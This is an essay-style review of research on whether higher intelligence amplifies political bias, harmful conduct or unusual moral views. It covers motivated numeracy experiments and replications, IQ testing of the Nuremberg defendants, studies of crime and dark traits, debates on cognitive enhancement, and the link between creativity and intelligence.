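Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, showed 1,111 American adults the results of an imaginary study. In one version, the study tested a cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Didn't use it | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't. Two misleading comparisons make the cream look effective. About three times as many users got better as got worse, but that leaves out what happens to rashes without the cream. Twice as many users as non-users got better, but there were more than twice as many users to begin with.

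The right comparison is between rates. Of the 298 users, 223 (75%) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 non-users (84%), so the users did worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer, and 59% of participants got their table wrong, more than the 50% expected from guessing.

Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about cities, some of which had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The columns gave the number of cities where crime had gone down and the number where it had gone up. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so that the numbers showed either that the ban cut crime or that it increased crime. They did the same with the skin-cream table, which made four versions in all, and each participant saw only one.

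Everyone also took a nine-question numeracy test. It includes puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, so a high score reflects the habit of checking one's answers as well as skill with numbers.

Kahan and colleagues expected numerate Democrats and Republicans to disagree about the table more than less numerate ones do. One citizen's opinion has almost no effect on gun laws, but a citizen whose opinion their friends reject could lose those friends' trust. People therefore have a motive to read evidence the way their own group would like, and numerate people are better able to do so. If Americans instead disagree about gun laws because many of them can't follow the evidence, numerate Democrats and Republicans should agree about the table more than less numerate ones do.

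### What the most numerate partisans did

People's politics made no real difference to how they read the skin-cream table. Among the top tenth for numeracy, 75% read that table correctly, but only 57% read the gun table correctly.

Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to compare people who got seven numeracy questions right with people who got three right. These are the percentage points by which the more numerate were likelier to read the gun table correctly:

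| | Right answer suits their side | Right answer suits the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 32 | 11 |
| Conservative Republicans | 21 | 3 |

Neither figure in the last column differed reliably from zero. As a result, partisans who were better with numbers disagreed more about the same data. People who answered three questions correctly on the numeracy test were 25 percentage points more likely to read the data correctly if the result suited their politics. For people who answered seven correctly, the gap was 45 points.

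The researchers argue that numerate people made the effort to reason carefully only when their first impression of the data went against their politics. If a quick look at the table suggested that the ban increased crime, a conservative had no reason to look again, but a liberal did, and a numerate liberal could find the mistake.

Numerate people were much more accurate than others when the correct answer fit their politics, but about as inaccurate as everyone else when it didn't. The title of Big Think's account, *The Smarter We Are, the Dumber About the Facts We Can Be*, is therefore wrong.

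The extra 20 points of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 36. The top tenth for numeracy was only about 110 people, and about half of them would have seen a gun table. The model used everyone's answers, but this is still a small group on which to base a claim about very able people.

An earlier experiment by Kahan gave a similar result without any arithmetic. As *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) describes it, Americans took the Cognitive Reflection Test and were told that it measures open-mindedness. Some were also told that people who accept climate change score higher, and others that sceptics do. Participants on the left thought the test more valid when told that people who accept climate change score higher, and those on the right when told that sceptics do. The difference was largest among the people who had scored highest on the test.

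### Educated opponents disagree more in surveys

Surveys of real opinions show something similar. In 2017, Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff analysed Americans' answers about six scientific subjects in the General Social Survey. On climate change, human evolution, the Big Bang and stem cell research, people with opposing political or religious identities disagreed more if they had more education or knew more science. They found little sign of this on nanotechnology or genetically modified food, which had not become political or religious disputes.

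Education and scientific knowledge aren't the same as intelligence, but at least one study that tested ability found the same result. Brittany Shoots-Reinhard and her colleagues questioned 1,267 US residents between February and July 2020. Political disagreement about COVID-19 was wider among those who did better on tests of numeracy and vocabulary (PsyPost, *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability*).

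A survey like this can't show whether able people disagree because they twisted the evidence or because they saw different evidence. The table experiment helps distinguish these explanations because everyone who reads a given version sees the same numbers.

### Most replications find no wider gap

*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team, in Australia, that reproduced the result, six that failed to, and three that got mixed results.

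One of the mixed results comes from *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and colleagues, 2021), for which a Swedish team set its analysis plan in advance. According to *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024), the team tested 3,000 people and did not find that numeracy generally increased the effect of politics.

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as a successful replication. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019) gave 746 Western Europeans a version of the experiment about immigration. They say they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect but found no extra polarization among highly numerate people. The amplification claim depends on that extra polarization.

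Kahan and his co-author Ellen Peters responded to the early failures by arguing that small samples of easily recruited volunteers don't resemble the American public. To meet this objection, Stagnaro and colleagues used a nationally representative panel, and one of the original researchers agreed beforehand that it was representative enough. Each of the 2,355 participants read a table that presented the original numbers as data on gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

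People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the result suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether the result suited them (a coefficient of 0.111) or not (0.110), so the most numerate partisans were no further apart than the rest.

On gun control alone, politics made a difference of 19 points among the less numerate half and only 2 points among the more numerate half. This is the opposite of what Kahan and colleagues found, though chance could explain the contrast. Only about 470 people would have had the gun version, somewhat fewer than in the original experiment, so this result doesn't refute their finding by itself. The five topics together are much stronger evidence against it.

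Maguire and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, gave 1,114 people tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and other pandemic topics, and Democrats and Republicans read them equally well. Yet in Shoots-Reinhard's survey, more able partisans disagreed more about COVID-19. If partisans can read the same table in the same way, their disagreement may come from having seen different information.

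### Two honest readers

Tappin and colleagues think prior beliefs could explain the original result without any political bias. Swapping the column headings changes which side the result favours, but it also changes whether the result fits what the participant already believed about gun laws. A Democrat who rereads a table that seems to show bans increasing crime may be defending the party, or may be sensibly checking a surprising result. Able people who check are more likely to find a mistake in their first reading, so the pattern could arise without party loyalty.

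Prior beliefs can also make people disagree about how good a study is. Suppose Nadia and Tom both start out thinking gun bans are equally likely to cut crime or increase it, and that studies on the question reach the right answer two times in three. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, multiplies the odds of a claim by the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. That ratio is 2/3 ÷ 1/3 = 2, so each study doubles the odds of its conclusion.

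Nadia's newspaper has covered three studies that found that bans cut crime. Her odds have risen from 1:1 to 8:1, or 89%. Tom's newspaper has covered three that found the opposite, and his odds have fallen to 1:8, or 11%. Both then read a new study reporting that bans cut crime. Nadia moves to 16:1 (94%) and Tom to 1:4 (20%). Both have moved toward the evidence and given it the same weight, but they are still 74 points apart.

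Suppose they also know that studies are right two times in three because a third are sound and always right, while the rest are so flawed that they are right only half the time. Before reading the new study, each would have given it a 33% chance of being sound. For Tom, the chance that it is sound and reports that bans cut crime was 1/3 × 1/9 = 1/27. The chance that it is flawed and reports the same thing was 2/3 × 1/2 = 9/27. These add up to 10/27, so now that he has read the result, he should give the study a 10% chance of being sound. The same calculation gives Nadia 47%.

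Two casual readers who have each seen only one earlier study make a useful comparison:

| Reader | Earlier studies | Bans cut crime: before | Bans cut crime: after | New study is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 3 in favour of bans | 89% | 94% | 47% |
| Tom | 3 against | 11% | 20% | 10% |
| Casual supporter | 1 in favour | 67% | 80% | 40% |
| Casual opponent | 1 against | 33% | 50% | 25% |

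The keen readers differ by 37 points on the quality of the new study, and the casual readers by 15. If able people follow the news more closely, a researcher would find able partisans the most divided over the same evidence, and might conclude that they are the most biased. But all four people in the table have updated correctly on what they read, and their only mistake is not noticing that their newspapers choose which studies to cover. The experiment in which people judged the Cognitive Reflection Test could have worked in much the same way, since someone who already thinks climate sceptics are closed-minded has reason to doubt a test on which sceptics score well.

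Kahan's *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* separates these possibilities by what determines the weight a person gives to new evidence. Nadia and Tom are unbiased because they both double the odds, whatever they would like to be true. Tom would show confirmation bias if he ignored the study because of his earlier beliefs, and politically motivated reasoning if he ignored it because of his politics. Kahan adds that politics can shape both the earlier belief and the weight, in which case political bias will look like ordinary confirmation bias. Tom's politics could also explain why he picked his newspaper.

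To measure the weight directly, Tappin and colleagues asked 501 Americans how likely each of 16 political claims was to be true. After each answer, participants saw the word "true" or "false", which they knew was right two times in three, and later they judged the claims again. The researchers then compared each person's new beliefs with the ones Bayes' rule required. In this study and a second one, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test came closer to those beliefs, and there was little evidence that they leaned more toward their own party.

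This is a weak test of whether able people are better at explaining evidence away, though, because a one-word message gives them nothing to argue with. But explaining evidence away doesn't always protect a belief. In a 1987 study by Ziva Kunda, cited by Tappin and colleagues, women who drank a lot of coffee criticised research linking heavy coffee drinking to a disease, yet became considerably more worried about getting it. Kahan and colleagues recorded how people read a table, but not whether it changed their minds about guns.

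Yu and Opfer found some further evidence for the role of prior beliefs when they gave the skin-cream and gun tables to 1,000 Americans. Numeracy didn't increase the effect of party or ideology. In an unplanned analysis, it did increase the effect of people's prior beliefs about the topic. This was as true of skin cream as of guns, though few people have a social reason to defend an opinion about skin cream. But more numerate participants did worse when the right answer was that crime or rashes decreased, which is odd, so it would be unwise to rely much on this result.

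Prior beliefs don't seem to fully explain the advantage of a politically welcome result. When Stagnaro and colleagues allowed for participants' earlier opinions, that advantage fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1. A few questions can't capture everything someone believes about gun laws, so the true figure may be lower, but people probably favour their own side to some extent.

### As biased as everyone else

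The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West had reached a similar conclusion about intelligence before the gun experiment. They study myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of one's own side. In one experiment, American students read about a car that was unusually dangerous to people in other vehicles. Some considered whether the United States should ban the car, which was German, while others considered whether Germany should ban an American car with the same safety record. The students were more willing to ban the German car, and those with high college entrance scores favoured their own country about as much as the others did.

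In a series of such studies, Stanovich and West found that myside bias was almost unrelated to intelligence. This surprised people because more intelligent participants tend to avoid many other reasoning errors. But students have a narrow range of ability, so a sample of them could hide a weak correlation.

The claim that clever people are more biased would need a positive correlation between intelligence and bias. Suppose people at IQ 100 favour their own side by 10 points. If intelligence corrected the bias, people at IQ 130 might favour theirs by 5 points, and if it amplified the bias, by 15. Stanovich and West's finding implies about 10 for both groups, and so does Stagnaro and colleagues' result if numeracy stands in for ability. These results favour the independence claim, at least for how people treat evidence.

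A bias that doesn't vary with ability could still do more harm in able people if they don't expect to have it. Someone who is used to being right about puzzles may bring the same confidence to a subject where they reason no more fairly than other people. The correlation doesn't show whether this happens.

### Whether able people's beliefs grow more extreme

Amplification doesn't require bias. Nadia and Tom started in the same place and became strongly opposed through honest reading, and people who start with a slight lean and choose newspapers to match would move further that way. The surveys give some support for amplification in belief, since educated and able opponents disagree more on certain subjects. The most likely cause is that able people take in more of what their own side publishes. There is little good evidence that they are better at fooling themselves.

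Even this support is limited to a few subjects that political or religious groups already fight over. Pennycook (2022) found that, across a wide range of scientific issues, basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of what people believed. Stronger political motivation did not increase polarization among cognitively sophisticated people. The surveys also measured people only once, so nobody has observed able people starting with moderate views and becoming more extreme.

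### From facts to morals

Whether a gun ban cuts crime is a factual question, and researchers can mark people's readings of the table as right or wrong. In an earlier draft of their paper, Kahan and colleagues acknowledge that citizens who agree on the facts will still judge what to do by different values, which none of these experiments measured.

Factual disagreements can look like moral ones, as they can in debates over harsh punishments. Suppose Nadia and Tom both want as few people as possible to die. Nadia calls a gun ban a duty because she believes it would reduce deaths, while Tom calls it reckless because he believes it would increase them. They disagree only about what bans do, and should agree once they know.

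Of the subjects in Drummond and Fischhoff's survey, stem cell research comes closest to a moral question, because many people oppose it on the grounds that destroying human embryos is wrong. Science can't show whether an embryo has a right to life, yet people who knew more science were further apart. This is a hint that amplification extends to moral views, but people may also have disagreed about how many diseases the research would cure.

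There are two reasons to expect skill in reasoning to widen disagreement more on moral questions than on factual ones. No experiment can prove someone wrong about rights, and moral opinions show loyalty to a group at least as well as factual ones do. On the other hand, abler people in ordinary samples were no more inclined than others to sacrifice one person to save five.

Researchers could adapt the experiment's swapped headings to test whether ability amplifies moral partiality. They could ask participants whether it is wrong for protesters to shout down a speaker, and vary only whether the speaker is from the left or the right. If ability amplifies partiality, partisans with an IQ of 130 will excuse their own side more than partisans with an IQ of 100 do. Researchers could then repeat the question after participants have argued the case with someone from the other side, to see whether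 the double standard survives reflection.

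## The Nuremberg defendants: high intelligence in the service of atrocity

Moral questionnaires can't show whether intelligence makes cruel people more dangerous, so people who worry that it does usually point to history. They often cite the Nazi leaders whom the Allies put on trial at Nuremberg in November 1945, because American prison staff gave the defendants an IQ test.

### An average of 128

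Gustave Gilbert, the prison psychologist, tested the defendants with a German adaptation of the Wechsler-Bellevue, then a standard intelligence test for adults. According to Blazeski (2016), in *At the Nuremberg trials several Nazi leaders achieved genius-level scores*, 21 defendants took it and averaged 128, roughly the top 3% of the population. Scientific American's *The Nazi and the Psychiatrist* credits the army psychiatrist Douglas Kelley with measuring Hermann Göring's IQ, while Davies, in *Psychiatrist Joel Dimsdale Deciphers Psyche of Nazi Leaders in New Book*, credits both men with the testing. Gilbert probably did most of the testing, because he spoke German and Kelley didn't.

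Famous Trials lists the individual scores, which run from 106 for Julius Streicher, who edited the anti-Semitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*, to 143 for Hjalmar Schacht, who ran the central bank and the economics ministry before the war. Göring scored 138. Nine of the 21 scored 130 or more, and all of them were above average.

The ranking is weak evidence of who was more intelligent. If the test had a reliability of 0.9, which is typical of good intelligence tests, each score had a standard error of about 5 points, so luck could account for the gap between Schacht and Göring. Random errors mostly cancel out in the average, but an error that affected everyone would not, and there are reasons to suspect such errors in both directions. David Wechsler had set the scoring by testing Americans, and a translated question may be easier or harder than the original. The men were also in poor shape. Walther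 Funk, the economics minister, often cried and needed sleeping pills, and Rudolf Hess had delusions and amnesia. But they enjoyed the test and wanted to do well. Even if the scoring was 10 points too generous, the true average would be 118, which is higher than about 88% of people score.

These scores refute the idea that high intelligence prevents people from pursuing monstrous aims. One clear case is enough, such as Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who scored 141 and ruthlessly suppressed opposition in the occupied Netherlands. Scott Aaronson was right that few great scientists supported the Nazis, but the Nobel laureates in physics Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark did so enthusiastically.

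These scores are much weaker evidence that intelligence makes atrocity more likely. The defendants were ministers, generals, admirals and senior officials, and people seldom get such jobs without being clever. If a party's members have the same range of ability as everyone else and it picks its leaders from the ablest tenth, those leaders will have an average IQ of about 126, whatever the party believes. Democracies also select for ability. In 2017, Ernesto Dal Bó and his colleagues found that Swedish politicians had scored higher on military entrance tests than the general population on average, and that members of parliament had scored higher than local councillors.

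Gilbert couldn't separate the effects of Nazism from those of high office without testing a comparison group, such as the ministers and generals whom the Nazis had pushed out, or the officers who tried to kill Hitler. Nobody tested such a group. The defendants also weren't a complete set of Nazi leaders, since Hitler, Himmler and Goebbels had killed themselves, and the tribunal tried Martin Bormann in his absence.

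Comparing the defendants with one another avoids some of this problem, since nearly all of them had held high office:

| Outcome of the trial | Defendants tested | Average IQ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquittal | 3 | 136 | 130 to 143 |
| Prison | 7 | 128 | 120 to 138 |
| Death sentence | 11 | 126 | 106 to 141 |

On average, the defendants who received harsher sentences were less clever, the opposite of what we might expect if ability had made these men worse. This is weak evidence, because there were only three acquittals and a sentence is a poor measure of how bad someone was. Clever defendants may also have defended themselves better, and German courts later convicted all three men the tribunal acquitted.

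Gilbert and Kelley also gave the defendants the Rorschach test, in which people describe what they see in inkblots. Experts who saw the records without names couldn't tell the Nazis' from other people's better than chance, according to Discover's *Rorschach Tests at the Nuremberg Trials*. Zillmer, Archer and Castino reanalysed the records in *Rorschach Records of Nazi War Criminals* and found no single mental disorder that fitted the whole group. Kelley had concluded that personalities like theirs "could be duplicated in any country of the world today". But psychologists now largely distrust the Rorschach, so the experts may have failed more because the test is weak than because the men were ordinary.

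### What their ability accomplished

A defendant's intelligence amplified the harm he did only if a less able man in the same job would have done less. Albert Speer, who scored 128, looks like the best example. As armaments minister he presided over a large rise in weapons production, which relied on forced labour and may have prolonged the war. But in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006), the historian Adam Tooze argues that much of the rise came from investments made before Speer took over, and that Speer's own publicity exaggerated the rest. If even this case is disputed, it will be hard to measure how much harm anyone's intelligence added.

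Two of the three lowest scorers held some of the most destructive jobs. Fritz Sauckel (118) ran the programme that deported about five million people for forced labour. Ernst Kaltenbrunner (113) ran the organisation that included the Gestapo and played a central part in the Holocaust. A person's office can increase the harm they do far more than another 20 IQ points could, so ability may matter mainly because it helps people get the office.

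It is also unclear how many of the defendants held extreme moral views that would have survived reflection. Göring told Gilbert that he had joined the party because it was revolutionary, not because of its ideology, and he sometimes admitted to Kelley that his real motive was to rule Germany himself. Many people are ambitious, but Göring let unusually little restrain him. He explained a former associate's murder to Kelley by saying that the man had been in his way. Hans Frank, who had governed occupied Poland, said he would be the first to admit his guilt, and Funk called himself morally guilty for signing laws that took Jews' property. Frank and Funk may have reached these judgments on reflection, or they may have said these things out of fear, hoping to avoid execution.

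The defendants' intelligence scores show that clever people can do terrible things, but not that reasoning led them to believe those things were right. Whether a consistent villain would be making a mistake is a separate question, and most of these men weren't consistent.

### Doctorates and engineering degrees

In January 1942, 15 senior officials met at a villa in Wannsee, on the edge of Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Eight had doctorates, mostly in law. Reinhard Heydrich, who chaired the meeting, did not have one, and neither did Adolf Eichmann, who prepared the minutes and had not finished school.

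Like the IQ scores, the doctorates partly reflect who got important jobs. German ministries recruited lawyers, and many German lawyers had doctorates, so a meeting of senior officials on a routine subject might have included nearly as many. Still, years of training in law, a subject largely concerned with justice, didn't stop these men from taking part in atrocities.

Figures for a whole profession are more informative because they can be compared with figures for the general population. The historian Michael Kater found in *Doctors under Hitler* (1989) that about 45% of German physicians joined the Nazi Party, a much higher share than in the population as a whole. Some believed in the party's racial theories, but joining also helped a doctor's career, and the expulsion of Jewish doctors had created vacancies. Doctors may have joined because they had more to gain, rather than because their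 intelligence or education made the ideology attractive.

Men without much education also took part in the killing. Christopher Browning's history *Ordinary Men* (1992) follows a reserve police battalion of about 500 men from around Hamburg, most of them middle-aged and working class. Before their first massacre, the commander offered to excuse men who didn't feel up to it, and only about a dozen accepted at once. The battalion eventually took part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews. Nobody measured these men's IQs, but their occupations suggest they were a fairly ordinary group. Their participation is a reason to doubt that Wannsee shows education makes people cruel.

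In 2009 the sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog published an analysis of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world, which found a more puzzling pattern. Among the 178 who had gone to university and whose subject they could identify, 78 (44%) had studied engineering, well above its share among graduates in those countries.

Gambetta and Hertog considered whether groups seek out engineers to build bombs, but found little sign of it. One explanation they favoured is disappointment. Engineering courses in countries such as Egypt took the most ambitious students, who then graduated into economies with few good jobs for them. Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find work, was an exception. But disappointment can't explain why engineers were also overrepresented among Islamists who grew up or studied in the West. For these cases, they proposed that engineering attracts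 or encourages a mindset that includes a liking for order and definite answers and a dislike of ambiguity. In their later book, *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), they add that engineers are more common on the violent far right than on the violent far left, where humanities and social science graduates are more common.

Physicists and mathematicians were not overrepresented, although they are presumably at least as able as engineers. The result therefore counts against intelligence as the cause and in favour of cognitive style and thwarted ambition. We can also infer almost nothing from it about a typical engineer, because only a tiny fraction of engineers join a violent group.

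### Crime and dark traits

Studies of whole populations avoid the problem of selection for high office, and their results are more reassuring. Thomas Frisell and his colleagues (2012) compared the test scores of 700,514 Swedish men at about age 18 with their later convictions for violent crime. Men with higher scores had fewer convictions. The association was about half as strong between full brothers (a coefficient of −0.10 instead of −0.19), so family background accounts for a good part of it, but not obviously all.

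In 1988, Terrie Moffitt and Phil Silva tested the standard objection to the link between low IQ and delinquency, which is that clever offenders avoid getting caught. They studied 13-year-olds in Dunedin, New Zealand, who reported their own offences in confidence. Offenders unknown to the police had scored about as low on IQ tests as those known to the police, and both groups had scored lower than the other children. Differences in who gets caught therefore didn't explain the link.

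But 13-year-olds steal bicycles and get into fights rather than commit fraud, and an able adult may be much better at hiding fraud than an able child is at hiding vandalism. *Criminal Genius* (2016), by the criminologist James Oleson, compared 465 people with an average IQ of about 149 with 756 others, and the high-IQ group reported more of many kinds of offence. Most of that group came from a society for people with very high scores and chose to answer a questionnaire about crime, so they may not resemble other very able people. They might also have been more willing to confess, or more inclined to boast. Still, the trend among people of ordinary ability may not hold for the very able.

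Conviction records are also weak evidence here because governments decide what counts as a crime. Wilhelm Frick, the interior minister, drafted laws that stripped Jews of their rights, and complained to Gilbert that Hitler hadn't wanted to do things legally enough. Much of what the defendants did was legal in Germany at the time. A study of German convictions in 1938 would have counted the people who broke Frick's laws as the offenders.

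Personality questionnaires, which don't depend on the law, can measure the three traits psychologists call the "dark triad": narcissism (a sense of superiority and entitlement), Machiavellianism (cynical manipulation) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). In a meta-analysis of 48 samples, Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues (2013) found that none of the three had a meaningful relationship with intelligence. This result supported neither the "evil genius" idea, that able people have more of these traits because they are better at exploiting others, nor the idea that less able people have more of them because manipulation makes up for what they can't achieve by skill. A larger meta-analysis by Moritz Michels (2022) also found no substantial link between intelligence and narcissism, but found small negative links for Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

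These results fit the independence claim and show at most a slight tendency for more able people to be less callous. But they rely largely on self-reports, and a clever manipulator may know which answers to avoid.

Even if able people are slightly less likely to be psychopathic, ability could still increase the harm that psychopaths do. Suppose psychopathy correlates at −0.1 with ability, and call the top 2.3% of the population for psychopathy "highly psychopathic". About 1.4% of people with an IQ of 130 would then qualify. If each of them did more than about 1.7 times as much damage as other highly psychopathic people, people with an IQ of 130 would still do more damage through psychopathy than an average group of the same size. The meta-analyses estimate only how common dark traits are, and nobody has a good estimate of the damage. Ability could also increase the good that kind people do,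 and kindness is far more common than psychopathy, so this example doesn't show that able people do more harm than good.

### Trust and a hard childhood

Ability may also affect people differently. *What Childhood Leaves Behind* (2026) used a nationally representative British sample of 24,140 people to study generalized trust, the belief that most people are trustworthy. People who did better on tests of memory, verbal fluency and reasoning trusted others more. This link was significantly weaker among those who had grown up disadvantaged, even after the researchers adjusted for their current circumstances.

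One explanation is that people learn how far to trust others from how others treat them, and that abler people learn whatever their surroundings support. A bright child in a safe neighbourhood may notice that cooperation usually works, while one whom adults have repeatedly let down has less reason to think so. Ability alone isn't enough to predict the outcome, as in the American finding that ability predicted a move away from traditional values only among people who went to college.

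This finding doesn't quite fit the amplification claim, though. If ability strengthened whatever outlook a childhood had produced, then among people from harsh backgrounds, the abler ones should trust others less. The study found a weaker link between ability and trust, not a reversed one. Trust is also mainly a belief about what other people are like, so someone can distrust strangers and still think it wrong to cheat them.

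### Making people cleverer before making them kinder

In *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement* (2008), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that raising intelligence would increase the harm people can do. Drugs or genetic changes that made people more intelligent would speed up science, which gives people more powerful weapons. It is easier to do great harm than great good, since one person can kill thousands in minutes but can rarely save thousands so quickly. As knowledge spreads, more people become able to cause a catastrophe, and only one of them has to want to. Persson and Savulescu concluded that raising intelligence would be dangerous unless people also became morally better, and they called for research into biological ways to strengthen altruism and the sense of fairness.

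The danger could grow without anyone's morals changing. In an invented example, making a terrible weapon takes an IQ of at least 145, and each year one in a million people who could make it would do so and use it. A country of ten million adults has about 13,500 people above 145, so the chance of an attack is about 1.3% a year. If everyone's IQ rose by 15 points, about 228,000 people would be above 145, and the chance would be about 20% a year.

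John Harris, another philosopher, replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). He objected that a treatment making people unable to do wrong would take away the freedom that makes good conduct worth praising. He also thought that better reasoning is itself a moral improvement, because prejudices such as racism rest partly on false beliefs, which evidence and education can correct. He added that humanity needs more science to deal with dangers such as disease and climate change. Persson and Savulescu answered that a treatment could make people care more about others without removing their ability to choose, and that people often know what is right but fail to do it.

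The Nuremberg defendants offer some evidence for each side. Baldur von Schirach, who led the Hitler Youth, blamed his anti-Semitism on a book he read at 17, and someone better at weighing evidence might not have believed it. Harris has this kind of case in mind. But Frick knew that the regime was systematically killing disabled people and did nothing. Correcting his beliefs about the killings wouldn't have helped, because they were already accurate. The finding that the abler of two siblings tends to be less authoritarian also supports Harris, though the average difference was only about a third of a standard deviation.

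Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on ways to raise human intelligence, reaches a conclusion closer to Harris's. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he asks whether much cleverer people would make advanced AI more or less likely to kill everyone. He starts with Nick Bostrom's "reversal test". Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would make it safer, and it would be an odd coincidence if the present level were the best possible one, so more intelligence would probably help. He admits that this isn't a proof.

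His second argument is that the danger depends on who gains intelligence. Societies usually rely on a large moral majority to restrain a minority who would do harm. If only a few people had access to higher intelligence, they could escape that restraint, but if everyone had access, the majority would get better at enforcing it. In the invented example above, the rise in IQ would also give the country many more people capable of detecting the weapon.

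This depends on the majority being on the right side. In Nazi Germany, the people the state restrained included those who hid Jews. Raising everyone's ability there might have made the police at least as effective as the rescuers.

He also accepts that it is easier to hurt people than to help them, but draws the opposite conclusion to Persson and Savulescu. Anybody with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. He thinks extra intelligence mostly helps people who want good results, because those take more understanding. Whether this is right depends on the harm. People can already stab someone, so making them cleverer would produce more surgeons without many more stabbings. But if a weapon is just beyond most people's ability, as in the invented example, extra intelligence puts it within reach of many more people.

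*HIA and X-risk part 2* lists reasons on the other side. Several are about people who are hard for society to correct:

- People who adopt a controversial technology for themselves or their children may be unusually reckless or ready to break norms.
- If others persecuted them for it, they might become selfish or nihilistic.
- People used to being the cleverest in the room may grow overconfident about when they can break a rule, and stop listening to advice.
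- Society developed its ways of teaching values, spotting lies and punishing bad behaviour for people of ordinary ability, and they may work less well on anyone far outside that range.

The last point is also an answer to the reversal test. Even if the present level of intelligence isn't ideal in itself, laws and customs have adapted to it and might not adapt quickly enough to a sudden rise.

Benson-Tilsen doesn't endorse this list. He says he was looking for anything that might change his mind, and that he considers many of the reasons, as stated, false or misleading in emphasis, although some give him real pause. He also marks some of his hopeful claims as guesses. He suspects that bullying and stifling schools push some very bright children toward dangerous AI research, but doesn't know whether this applies to 4% of such researchers or 40%. He suggests that children with enough equally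 bright friends would grow up more inclined to work with other people, but describes this idea as "quite speculative".

The first two reasons on the list concern who would use the technology and how others would treat them, so they could hold even if intelligence has no effect on morals. The third is closer to a claim about intelligence itself. Research on dark traits and most research on crime give it little support, though Oleson's volunteers are a possible exception. Creative people, who are more common among able people, may also be more willing to bend rules.

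## Creative people and unusual moralities

Creative people have a reputation for ignoring rules that everyone else takes for granted. Someone who does this in painting or physics might also do it in ethics, and the originality claim depends on an argument of roughly this kind:

1. Creative people produce many ideas that hardly anyone else has.
2. Creative people are more common among the able.
3. People who have uncommon ideas about other subjects will have them about right and wrong too.
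4. So unusual moralities should be more common among the able.

Creative people are somewhat more common among the able, but researchers have barely tested whether creativity carries over into ethics.

### How much creativity rises with intelligence

Psychologists usually count an idea as creative if it is new and suited to its purpose. Their tests mostly measure divergent thinking, the ability to think of many different answers to an open question. In the most common test, the Alternate Uses Task, people list uses for an object such as a bottle or a newspaper. Researchers then count the uses or have judges rate how original they are. The ratings matter more here, since someone could list 20 things to wrap in newspaper without having an unusual idea.

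Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking*, combined 112 studies with 34,610 participants and found a correlation of 0.25 between the two. It rose to between 0.31 and 0.37 under certain conditions, such as when researchers told people to be creative and scored originality. Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues (2021), in *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?*, found a weaker correlation of 0.16 between intelligence and creative achievement across 30 studies.

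Suppose the top 2.3% of the population for divergent thinking count as highly creative. If scores on divergent thinking correlate with IQ at 0.25, about 1.9% of people at IQ 100 would be highly creative, compared with about 6% at IQ 130. But only about 7% of highly creative people would have IQs above 130, because so few people score that high.

Many writers believe that the link between intelligence and creativity fades above an IQ of about 120. If they are right, someone at 145 is no more likely to be creative than someone at 120, so creativity is no reason to expect stranger moralities from the very able than from the fairly able.

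Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020), in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, trace the belief that creativity stops rising with IQ above about 120 to a misreading of J. P. Guilford, who pioneered research on divergent thinking. Guilford said that a high IQ is almost necessary for great creativity but doesn't guarantee it. That could be true even if creativity rises steadily with IQ, and Guilford found a gradual rise when he looked for a threshold. Researchers who do find one have often split their sample at an IQ of 120 and compared the two groups. The upper group covers a narrow range of IQs, which weakens the correlation between IQ and creativity within it whether or not a threshold exists. Weiss and colleagues used methods that avoid the split, found no threshold in samples of 456 and 438 people, and recommended abandoning the hypothesis.

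In a much larger study, *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, Chiang, Siu and colleagues (2026) tested 9,358 students from an enrichment programme in Hong Kong. They found no break at an IQ of 120, but the number of uses students listed for an object seemed to rise more slowly with IQ above about 102. Below that point, 10 more IQ points went with about one more use, and above it with only about 0.3. At that rate, students with an IQ of 135 would list less than one more use than students with an IQ of 105, when the average was 11.6. However, the students' average IQ was about 120, so probably only a tenth of them scored below 102, and the model with a break fitted barely better than a straight line. The researchers also counted ideas without rating their originality.

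### Having an idea and believing it

Creativity may not carry over well even between neighbouring subjects. In the early 1990s, the psychologist John Baer had students write poems and stories, make collages and invent mathematical puzzles. Judges' ratings of a student's work on one task did little to predict their ratings of the same student's work on another.

A second difficulty is that people can think of an idea without accepting it. A novelist can invent a society with a horrifying moral code while living by an ordinary one. The tests measure how easily people produce ideas, but someone with an unusual morality has to accept its ideas and keep accepting them after thinking about the objections.

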